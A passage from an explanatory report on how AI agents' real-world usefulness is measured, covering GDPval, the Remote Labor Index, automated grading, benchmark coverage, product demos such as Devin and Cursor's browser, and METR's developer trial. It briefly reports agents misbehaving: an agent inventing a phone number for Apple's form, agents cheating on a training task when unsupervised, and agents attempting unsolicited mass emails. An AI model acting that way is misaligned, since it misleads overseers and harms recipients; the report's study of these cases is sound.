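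Work that loses such a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate the cases that GPT-5 lost, and the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version.

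The earlier formula, r < ph, gives a rough estimate of usefulness from these results. Experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, and 39% of 404 minutes is 158, which is more than the review time, so trying it first saves time. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, which gives only 51 minutes, so trying it first would slow the work down. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 produces its output 90 times faster than an expert, but that an expert who tries it once, checks the output and redoes the task if the output is bad works only 1.12 times faster overall. The second figure is probably too low for routine cases, because the calculation assumes that the expert redoes acceptable work from scratch. It also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic error that the expert misses.

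GDPval tasks are more fully specified than most work. Each request contains all the context, and the agent never has to ask anyone a question. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Would a client pay for it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 complete freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who sold samples of past work for $41 on average. Each project includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the product the freelancer delivered. The professionals needed 28.9 hours per project on average,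 with a median of 11.5, and the median project price was $200.

Three people judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work, especially design work, could meet the items and still fall short of a professional standard.

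When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing, and code for interactive charts.

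Mazeika and colleagues report that the graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. But two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about as often, because both would nearly always say no. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents improve, because more cases will be close calls.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The figures below for Manus come from Mazeika and colleagues. Those for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The next three come from the Scale Labs leaderboard, and the last, for a model released in November 2026, comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

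| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Scale Labs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Scale Labs |
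| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Some of the early increase came from better set-ups. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was running models in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. It had also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. METR's agents never had such a reviewer. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

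Still, Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, a bigger gain than all agents together had made in the year after launch. In late 2025 it was reasonable to cite the RLI as evidence that agents could do almost no freelance work from start to finish, but the 2.5% figure is now too low by a factor of sixteen. Fable 5.2's work did not match the freelancer's on the other 141 projects.

### Why the two tests disagreed

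GDPval and the RLI appeared in the same month and seemed to contradict each other. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the RLI.

The grading standard can't explain this. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's finished work. The RLI also requires that a client would accept the result, but most of GPT-5's work on GDPval would have met a similar requirement. If it lost at most 61% of comparisons, and about 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use.

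Length is a more plausible explanation, since the RLI's projects take people about four times as long on average. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents couldn't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. METR's time horizons, which depend on longer tasks being harder for agents, therefore don't work on the RLI.

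That leaves the kind of work as the main reason. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which agents can produce by writing text and code. The RLI includes much more design, animation, audio and 3D modelling, because these make up a large share of real freelance work and earlier benchmarks had mostly ignored them. Doing this work well requires an agent to operate graphical programs and check how the result looks or sounds. In 2025 agents did this badly, and the RLI's graders often rejected work for faults that anyone who opened the file would have noticed. So GPT-5 could be close to professionals at writing reports and very poor at animation, and a single figure for "knowledge work" depends on how much of each the test contains.

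Both tests leave out much of what a job involves. The RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could take over whole professions.

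Epoch AI has since tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects, where the agent has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. A month later Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The two results are compatible, because a report that meets two thirds of the criteria may save a colleague a lot of work even though an employer would still send it back.

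### When a model does the grading

Human grading takes a lot of time. At an hour each, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons would take experts about 2,000 hours for every model. The RLI's graders spend an average of 11 minutes on a project, but three of them judge each of 240 projects, which adds up to more than 130 hours. This makes grading by a language model attractive.

OpenAI built such a grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap is larger than it sounds because the agreement measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The experts beat that baseline by at most 21 points, and the automated grader by at most 16. The automated grader was also less accurate on the work of OpenAI's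 stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own output. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

The Center for AI Safety compared an automated judge with human graders on the RLI. The judge was an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned its strictness on four earlier agents so that it accepted about 3% of their projects, as the human graders had. They then applied it to two newer models. The judge reported an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, while the human graders had found 6.3% and 8.3%.

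The judge had learned roughly how often to accept the older agents' work, but it couldn't tell good work from work that only looked good. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and judges are bad at using such software for the same reason the agents are. As agents get better at making their work look polished, a judge tuned on older agents is likely to accept too much, which makes progress look faster than it is.

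The automated judge was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Automated grading can help show which of two agents is better, but measuring the share of work that people would accept requires human graders.

GDPval-AA is a version of GDPval in which a language model compares the work of different agents. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes it in its index of model performance. Agents get Elo ratings, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one agent's work beats the other's. In June 2026 Fable 5 had a rating of 1,932 and Opus 4.8 a rating of 1,890, according to CodingFleet, which reproduces figures from Anthropic. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means the grader would prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time. The ratings don't measure how often either model's work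 is as good as a professional's, so they shouldn't be compared with the 47.6% from OpenAI's human graders. They also give little idea of how much acceptance differs, since people accepted almost twice as many projects from Fable 5 as from Opus 4.8 on the RLI.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

GDPval and the RLI cover a wider range of work than most benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used O\*NET, a government database that describes what people do in each of 1,016 occupations. A language model read a sample of tasks from each benchmark and matched them to the occupations and skills they involve. On 90 examples that people also checked, agreement was about 90%.

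The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields are also largely digital but hardly appear. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks belong to it. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering they are 71% and 0.7%. Most tasks require finding information and working with computers, and almost none involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

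Wang and colleagues attribute this concentration on code mainly to convenience. Benchmark makers prefer work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically, as they can with code. They can't do this with a manager's decision about which of two projects to cancel, because the goal is open to dispute and the result may take a year to show. The focus on code is partly justified, since an agent that programs well can automate tasks in many other fields. But a high average score on existing benchmarks mostly reflects programming, so it doesn't show that agents can do the work of managers or lawyers.

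The study counts tasks and doesn't test how well agents do them, so there is little evidence either way about how well they work in the missing fields. Its measure of coverage is lenient, because a single task is enough to count a field as covered. Even so, all 43 benchmarks together covered only 56.5% of the categories of work in the database. GDPval, with 220 tasks, covered the most, at 47.8%.

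## What does a demo prove?

Demos show the public much of the work that benchmarks leave out. One genuine success proves that an agent can do the task, but viewers rarely know how many attempts it took.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 15% of attempts, and its makers try ten times in private. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the makers have an 80% chance of at least one success to film. A viewer wants to know whether the agent in the film is this one or a much better one that succeeds 90% of the time. With ten private attempts, the better agent is almost certain to produce a success, which makes it only 1.25 times as likely as the worse one to produce such a film. If the makers had announced a single attempt in advance and promised to show the result whatever happened, the better agent would have been six times as likely to succeed, even though the footage could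 be identical.

Presenters also choose the task. If an agent always solves the same 15% of tasks and always fails the rest, its makers can repeat a live demo without a failure by picking a task it solves. Letting a stranger choose the task would probably expose its failures.

A demo can't show even that a task is possible for an agent unless the agent really did the task. Critics disputed whether Devin, one of the first products sold as an autonomous programmer, had done the task claimed at its launch.

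### Devin and the Upwork job

The startup Cognition launched Devin on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) included videos in which Devin built a website, fixed a bug in the SymPy mathematics library and trained an AI model. Wu also said that Devin could do "real jobs on Upwork", the freelance site. In the video of one such job, Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer vision model, then compiled a report on the results.

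According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client's job post had instead asked for detailed instructions on how to run some existing models on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the post's first sentence, which mentioned the models but not the instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. One of the errors Devin fixed on screen was in a file it had created itself. The client later published a video about what Devin had got wrong.

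Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in detail in April 2024. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, he did the client's job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and didn't do it. Brown still called what Devin did "kind of impressive". But he said Cognition's statement that viewers could watch Devin get paid for the work was "a lie", as Tangermann quotes him in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*. ITPro asked Cognition for comment in early 2025 and had no reply by publication.

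The video supports the modest claim that an agent in early 2024 could get an unfamiliar computer vision model running and recover from some of its own errors. It doesn't show that Devin could do that client's job, because nobody asked Devin to do it.

Wu's announcement also contained much better evidence about reliability than the videos. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the original SWE-bench, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help. That was a large advance, but Devin still failed about six times out of seven. Gergely pointed this out the same month in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, while news reports were describing a machine that could do a programmer's job.

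### A month of other people's tasks

Answer.AI, an AI research lab, later spent a month using Devin for its own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists all 20 tasks the team tried, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive.

| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
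| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin's first two tasks went well. It copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention, and told the user which menus to click to set up access. A colleague had it build a tool for tracking planets, sending all the instructions from a phone. If the team had written a post at that point, it could truthfully have reported two successes out of two. The other 18 tasks produced one more success, a set of research notes on how to build a chat bot. The team graded it generously, since the code in the notes was useful as a sketch but didn't quite work.

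Many of the failures took a lot of time. The team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway doesn't have. The team counted this task as inconclusive because it was impossible. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. At a 15% success rate, trying the agent first on a 90-minute job saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than 14 minutes.

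With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, even if they were a random sample of the team's work. None of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, but that could be chance. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, none would have been among those nine about 14% of the time. The team found no way to predict which tasks would work. Several failures involved nbdev, a tool for writing programs in notebooks, so a firm with more common tools might have done better. According to ITPro, Cognition advised users to start with small tasks they already know how to do.

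Even so, this is much better evidence about Devin's reliability than the launch videos, because people who weren't selling Devin chose the tasks and published every result. But Cognition has since released Devin 2.2 and says it uses Devin to build Devin, so the 15% can't be applied to an agent sold in late 2026.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, announced a more ambitious demo on 14 January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin described hundreds of agents that had spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. The experiment tested ways to coordinate so many agents. In Lin's first attempt, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. When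 Lin removed the waiting, the agents avoided the hard tasks. The version that worked had planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue.

Most people heard about the browser, however. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" in a post that drew more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

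Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. The programmer also checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor had published no build instructions and hadn't identified any version as working. As embedding-shapes acknowledged, the announcement never quite said that the browser worked, but its screenshots and wording gave that impression.

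Lin gave an explanation in an interview about the browser, which is called FastRender (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running and making thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have made them wait for one another, so Lin let them introduce small errors, which other agents usually fixed a few commits later. At the peak rate, 100 commits cover a few minutes. If the commits that embedding-shapes checked came from a period like that, the check proves that the published version was broken, but not that the browser had never worked. Still, Cursor could have avoided the question by publishing a version that ran.

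Within days, Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that a newer snapshot of the agents' work fixed the build problems. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, followed the new build instructions and got a working browser window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a note with the same title as Lin's post. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own website was legible, with some misplaced quotation marks. This confirmed that the program could display real web pages, but because Willison was running a later version, he couldn't confirm what the agents had produced by the end of their uninterrupted week.

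"From scratch" was also too strong. The agents had used an existing library, Taffy, for some page layouts, and had brought in an existing JavaScript engine because other agents hadn't finished writing one. Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. Software Improvement Group quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who says the agents' planning documents show that they also used two existing browser projects, Servo and Chromium, as guides. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts, and began to remove them, but denied that the agents had only combined existing libraries. They were developing other parts themselves, including the code that applies style rules and the code that draws the page. JavaScript, which many websites need, was switched off at the time of the interview.

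Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, gave perhaps the fairest verdict in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He was impressed that the browser worked at all and that agents could manage so much code, even poorly, but he said it was "definitely not a good browser engine". Servo and Ladybird, another open-source browser, do much more with about a million lines each.

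### One person, one agent, three days

The critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser too, directing a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, over three days. The agent wrote 20,000 lines of Rust, the language of both projects, without using any third-party libraries. The browser relies on the operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports downloading the finished browser and opening the same website in it. Nearly everything was in the right place, but one image was missing.

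The person who found the 34 errors proved 11 days later that agents could write a basic browser, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the errors that they couldn't. Cursor had overstated what its demo showed. The second demo was better evidence of what agents could do, because anyone could download the program and run it.

The two demos differ as evidence for other claims. Cursor's run was supposed to show that large groups of agents can do what one agent can't. Willison had believed that a browser would require such a group and millions of lines of code, but he changed his mind after seeing the small one. Displaying a web page is therefore no evidence that anyone needs 2,000 agents, though the group may still have been useful, since Cursor's project was attempting more, including its own JavaScript engine. Cursor's run may be evidence of autonomy, because Lin says that nobody could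 steer the agents once they had started. The small browser isn't, because embedding-shapes, a skilled engineer, steered the agent throughout.

Lin's announcement also mentioned two less spectacular results. Agents had rewritten part of Cursor's product so that video rendering ran 25 times faster, and Cursor had merged the code. They had also spent three weeks moving Cursor's code from one web framework to another. That change passed the automatic checks but still needed careful review. The merged change is the most relevant item in the announcement for judging whether such agents are useful, though Cursor was also selling the agents. The following month, Cursor offered a version of the system to paying customers, according to *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*.

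### Why benchmarks can also understate ability

A single run can be much better evidence than these launches were. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that researchers should run some demos to complement benchmarks, and report them properly. In what they call an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts a long real-world task once or a few times, and researchers study the record of what it did.

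They identify open-world evaluations by five dimensions, none of them decisive. An evaluation counts as more open-world if it involves live users or services, if the task would take a person days or weeks, if there are few enough tasks to inspect each one closely, if people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and if the conclusions rest mainly on the logs rather than a single score. An agent playing a video game in a closed environment for weeks can qualify. A project in which agents find security holes in Firefox may not qualify if the aim is to fix Firefox and nobody systematically documents what the agents did.

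Part of their argument for such runs is that benchmarks can make agents look worse than they are. One reason is cost. The longest demos cost thousands of dollars each, and a benchmark has to repeat its tasks across many agents. At $1,000 per task, a 500-task benchmark would cost half a million dollars per agent, so benchmark makers choose shorter tasks and set lower budgets.

Another reason is that agents get stuck on things unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep machines off a website), a limit on requests or a button that doesn't respond. Suppose a task takes an agent through 20 web pages, and each page has a 5% chance of stopping it with such an obstacle. An agent that never makes a mistake of its own would finish only 36% of its runs (0.95²⁰). In a single run, a person can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue, but doing this across hundreds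 of tasks isn't practical.

Kapoor and colleagues also point out that a benchmark score is an average, while early warning requires an upper bound on what agents can do. An agent that can do something today with a large budget and some help may soon do it cheaply and alone, and institutions need time to prepare.

These arguments apply to claims that something is possible. But a firm that wants to run an agent without supervision will encounter the same CAPTCHAs, so 36% is the right number for that firm.

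### An agent publishes an app

To try out the method, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they wanted to know whether an agent could get through the bureaucracy of publishing, not whether it could program. That bureaucracy included security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, screenshots, questionnaires and Apple's review.

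They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a scaffold made for long tasks, and gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The main measure of success was whether the app appeared in the store. They also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable interventions from those the agent's failings caused. They told the agent it was being tested and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

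The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve the app for its store. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a scaffold crash. The fifth was avoidable. The agent had lost track of the login details for the Apple account, asked for help, and then found a stored key and continued.

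The run cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app took $25 of that, and the agent spent the other $975 checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it delegated the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The researchers also read the logs and found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, using one from a range reserved for fiction. Earlier in the same run, it had asked for help when it couldn't find the login details. An evaluation that recorded only the outcome would have missed the invented number, and so would anyone who looked at the app. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their instructions may have encouraged the invention, because they had told the agent that requests for help would count against it.

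The published app had faults too. A sound switch did nothing, and the screenshots in the App Store had visible formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so publication there is about as weak a guarantee of quality as passing the tests.

This is strong evidence that an agent could get a simple app published with very little help, but weak evidence that it could do so reliably. At the usual 5% significance level, one success in one try rules out only success rates below 5%. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the demo didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. Because spammers could do the same thing, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they made the result public.

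### The C compiler

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran a much harder test in February 2026. Over two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, which translates source code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. Kapoor and colleagues report that it passed 99% of a demanding test suite from GCC, a standard C compiler. It also compiled several large real-world programs, including the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL.

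The compiler had serious weaknesses. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something that had worked before. The first entry in its public issue tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program that beginners write.

Enthusiasts saw Carlini's experiment as months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues think both sides had a point, because it wasn't clear what the experiment was measuring. It was a success as a test of whether agents can work productively for weeks on a well-specified problem, but closer to a failure as a test of whether they can produce a compiler fit for professional use.

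The compiler was better evidence from the start than Cursor's announcement, because it was tested on an existing test suite and on programs other people had written, while Cursor offered a line count and a few screenshots. But both projects had an advantage that most software work lacks. Browsers and compilers have detailed public specifications, and an agent can check its progress against existing tests or, in Cursor's case, reference images. A Cloudflare engineer had the same advantage in using Claude to reproduce 94% of the functions of Next.js, a popular web framework, for about $1,100. Existing test suites defined the target, and existing software supplied much of what the new version did. Ambitious demos tend to use tasks like these, so success in them may not carry over to a project whose users don't yet know what they want.

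### What to ask of a demo

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations to people who run open-world evaluations. Readers can turn each one into a question for anyone who publishes a demo.

The most important question about a demo is what ability the run is supposed to show. Cognition said Devin was doing a particular freelance job, but the video showed it doing something else. Lin was studying how agents coordinate, but the public judged the run by the browser the agents built. In both cases, much of the later argument was about claims that the run hadn't tested.

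Readers also need to know who helped the agent, when and why. Kapoor and colleagues list all five interventions and admit that blaming the crash on the scaffold was a judgement call. In another experiment they describe, agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, but when it and Codex worked alone, both cheated. If the report had left out the guidance, readers would have wrongly concluded that Claude Code could do the task on its own.

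A demo is easier to check when outsiders can read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues released theirs, and embedding-shapes could examine Cursor's browser only because the code and its history were public. Viewers of the Devin video had to work out from the footage that Devin was fixing a file it had created.

Someone should also have been watching while the agent ran. Kapoor and colleagues checked on their agent every day and still didn't notice the phone number until later. Agents in AI Village, a long-running project where they pursue open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The researchers therefore suggest having a second agent review the first one's actions as they happen.

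How much a demo proves depends partly on what happened before the run being shown. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs to find faults in the set-up. They did two, and all their preparation, including the dry runs, took about eight hours of work and $50. Dry runs are worryingly similar to unpublished attempts, because the agent attempts much of the same task and the researchers then improve the conditions. But these two stopped before submission to Apple, which was the step being tested, and the paper reports them. The demo would be weaker evidence if the researchers had made ten unreported attempts at the whole task.

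The last question is what the demo cost, ideally including failed attempts, because far more people could repeat a $10,000 project than one that cost millions. For Cursor's browser, published estimates of the number of tokens used (the chunks of text by which companies charge for models) differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Kapoor and colleagues estimate about 3 billion tokens, at a cost of $10,000 to $50,000. Briefly's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, a summary of an opinion piece, gives 10 to 20 trillion. Lin wrote that the agents had used "trillions of tokens" on a single goal, and a screenshot in Willison's interview, taken during a later run, appears to show about 13 billion for a single group of agents. The lower estimate is therefore probably much too low.

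Even a demo with good answers to all six questions is still based on a small number of runs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank agents, since one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts, where feasible. Experts also need a lot of time to judge the results. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful reader may miss a detail as small as a phone number. When people are allowed to help, it can be hard to tell how much the agent contributed.

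Other researchers also can't repeat such a run exactly. Apple may change its forms, and a later agent can find new material online, including the published account of the first run. Releasing the logs lets outsiders check what happened, but it also gives the next agent a worked example.

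## What did the 2025 trial of experienced developers find?

Benchmarks and demos test what an agent produces, but not whether people work faster with it. METR tested this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in detail and gives 21 possible explanations for the slowdown.

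### Real tasks and a coin flip

METR recruited 16 active contributors to large, popular open-source projects. They had on average worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code on average. They included scikit-learn, a compiler for the programming language Haskell, and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript.

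Each developer gave METR a list of real work they wanted to do on their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to split larger jobs into tasks of two hours or less. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then simulated a coin flip to decide whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported the active time they spent on each task, including time on changes that reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

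Most of the developers used Cursor, the AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The trial tested agents only in part, because the developers used Cursor's agent mode on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. They also used its chat and its autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. In *Not So Fast*, an early analysis of the trial, Newman (2025) notes that none of the developers had yet adopted Claude Code or Codex, which were very new.

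The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Several earlier field studies instead counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity if developers write wordier code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

### Each developer as their own comparison

METR assigned tasks, rather than developers, to be done with or without AI, so each developer worked under both conditions. A developer's speed and a project's difficulty therefore affected both sides of the comparison. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one unusually fast person or one difficult project could have hidden the effect of AI. The remaining variation in METR's design comes mostly from differences between tasks, which average out much better over 246 tasks than differences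 between people would over 16 developers.

The simplest estimate divides the average time on AI-allowed tasks by the average time on the others. By that measure, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. But the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

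log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε stands for everything else that affects the time. The coefficient β compares tasks that the developers had expected to take equally long. Since the equation uses logarithms, allowing AI multiplies the time by e to the power β. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which gives a ratio of 1.19, or 19% more time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

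The forecasts don't have to be accurate for this to work. Developers made them before knowing the result of the coin flip, so a developer who always underestimates does so for both groups of tasks.

### Everyone had expected a speedup

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the trial and paid them more for more accurate predictions.

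| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers, forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The developers hardly changed their minds after doing the work. The gap between their estimates and the measured result is the more secure of the trial's two main findings. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the interval, their estimate of a 20% saving was off by 22 percentage points. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) called the developers' poor estimates a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown, and more likely to hold in other settings. It considered putting them in the title of its main chart, but led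 with the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and thought a title about overestimation would play down a real effect.

The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they weren't bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They could also roughly rank their tasks by how much AI would help. There was no slowdown on tasks where they predicted that AI would save at least a third of the time, and the smaller the saving they predicted, the larger the slowdown was.

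The developers also had little to base that average on. Nobody did the same task twice, so each developer had to imagine how long the AI-allowed tasks would have taken without AI. METR then asked for a single estimate covering all of those tasks.

People sometimes underestimate their speedup too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which developers hired through Upwork all wrote the same simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. In a study of 252 doctors who used AI to write up their notes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but this belief had no overall association with the change in measured time. Subtracting the 39 points by which METR's developers were wrong would therefore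 not reliably correct someone's reported speedup, because the report could be too high or too low and there is no way to tell without a measurement.

### Work that felt faster

Domenic Denicola, the only active maintainer of jsdom, took part on weekends in March and April 2025. Denicola had used chatbots and autocomplete for programming but had no significant experience with agents.

On one AI-allowed task, Denicola investigated why a test sometimes took more than 70 seconds. The work was forecast to take 30 minutes but took more than four hours. Writing a large set of tests, forecast to take one hour, also took more than four. Such cases prove little by themselves, since both tasks might have taken even longer without AI, and forecasts were too high on some tasks and too low on others, whether or not AI was allowed.

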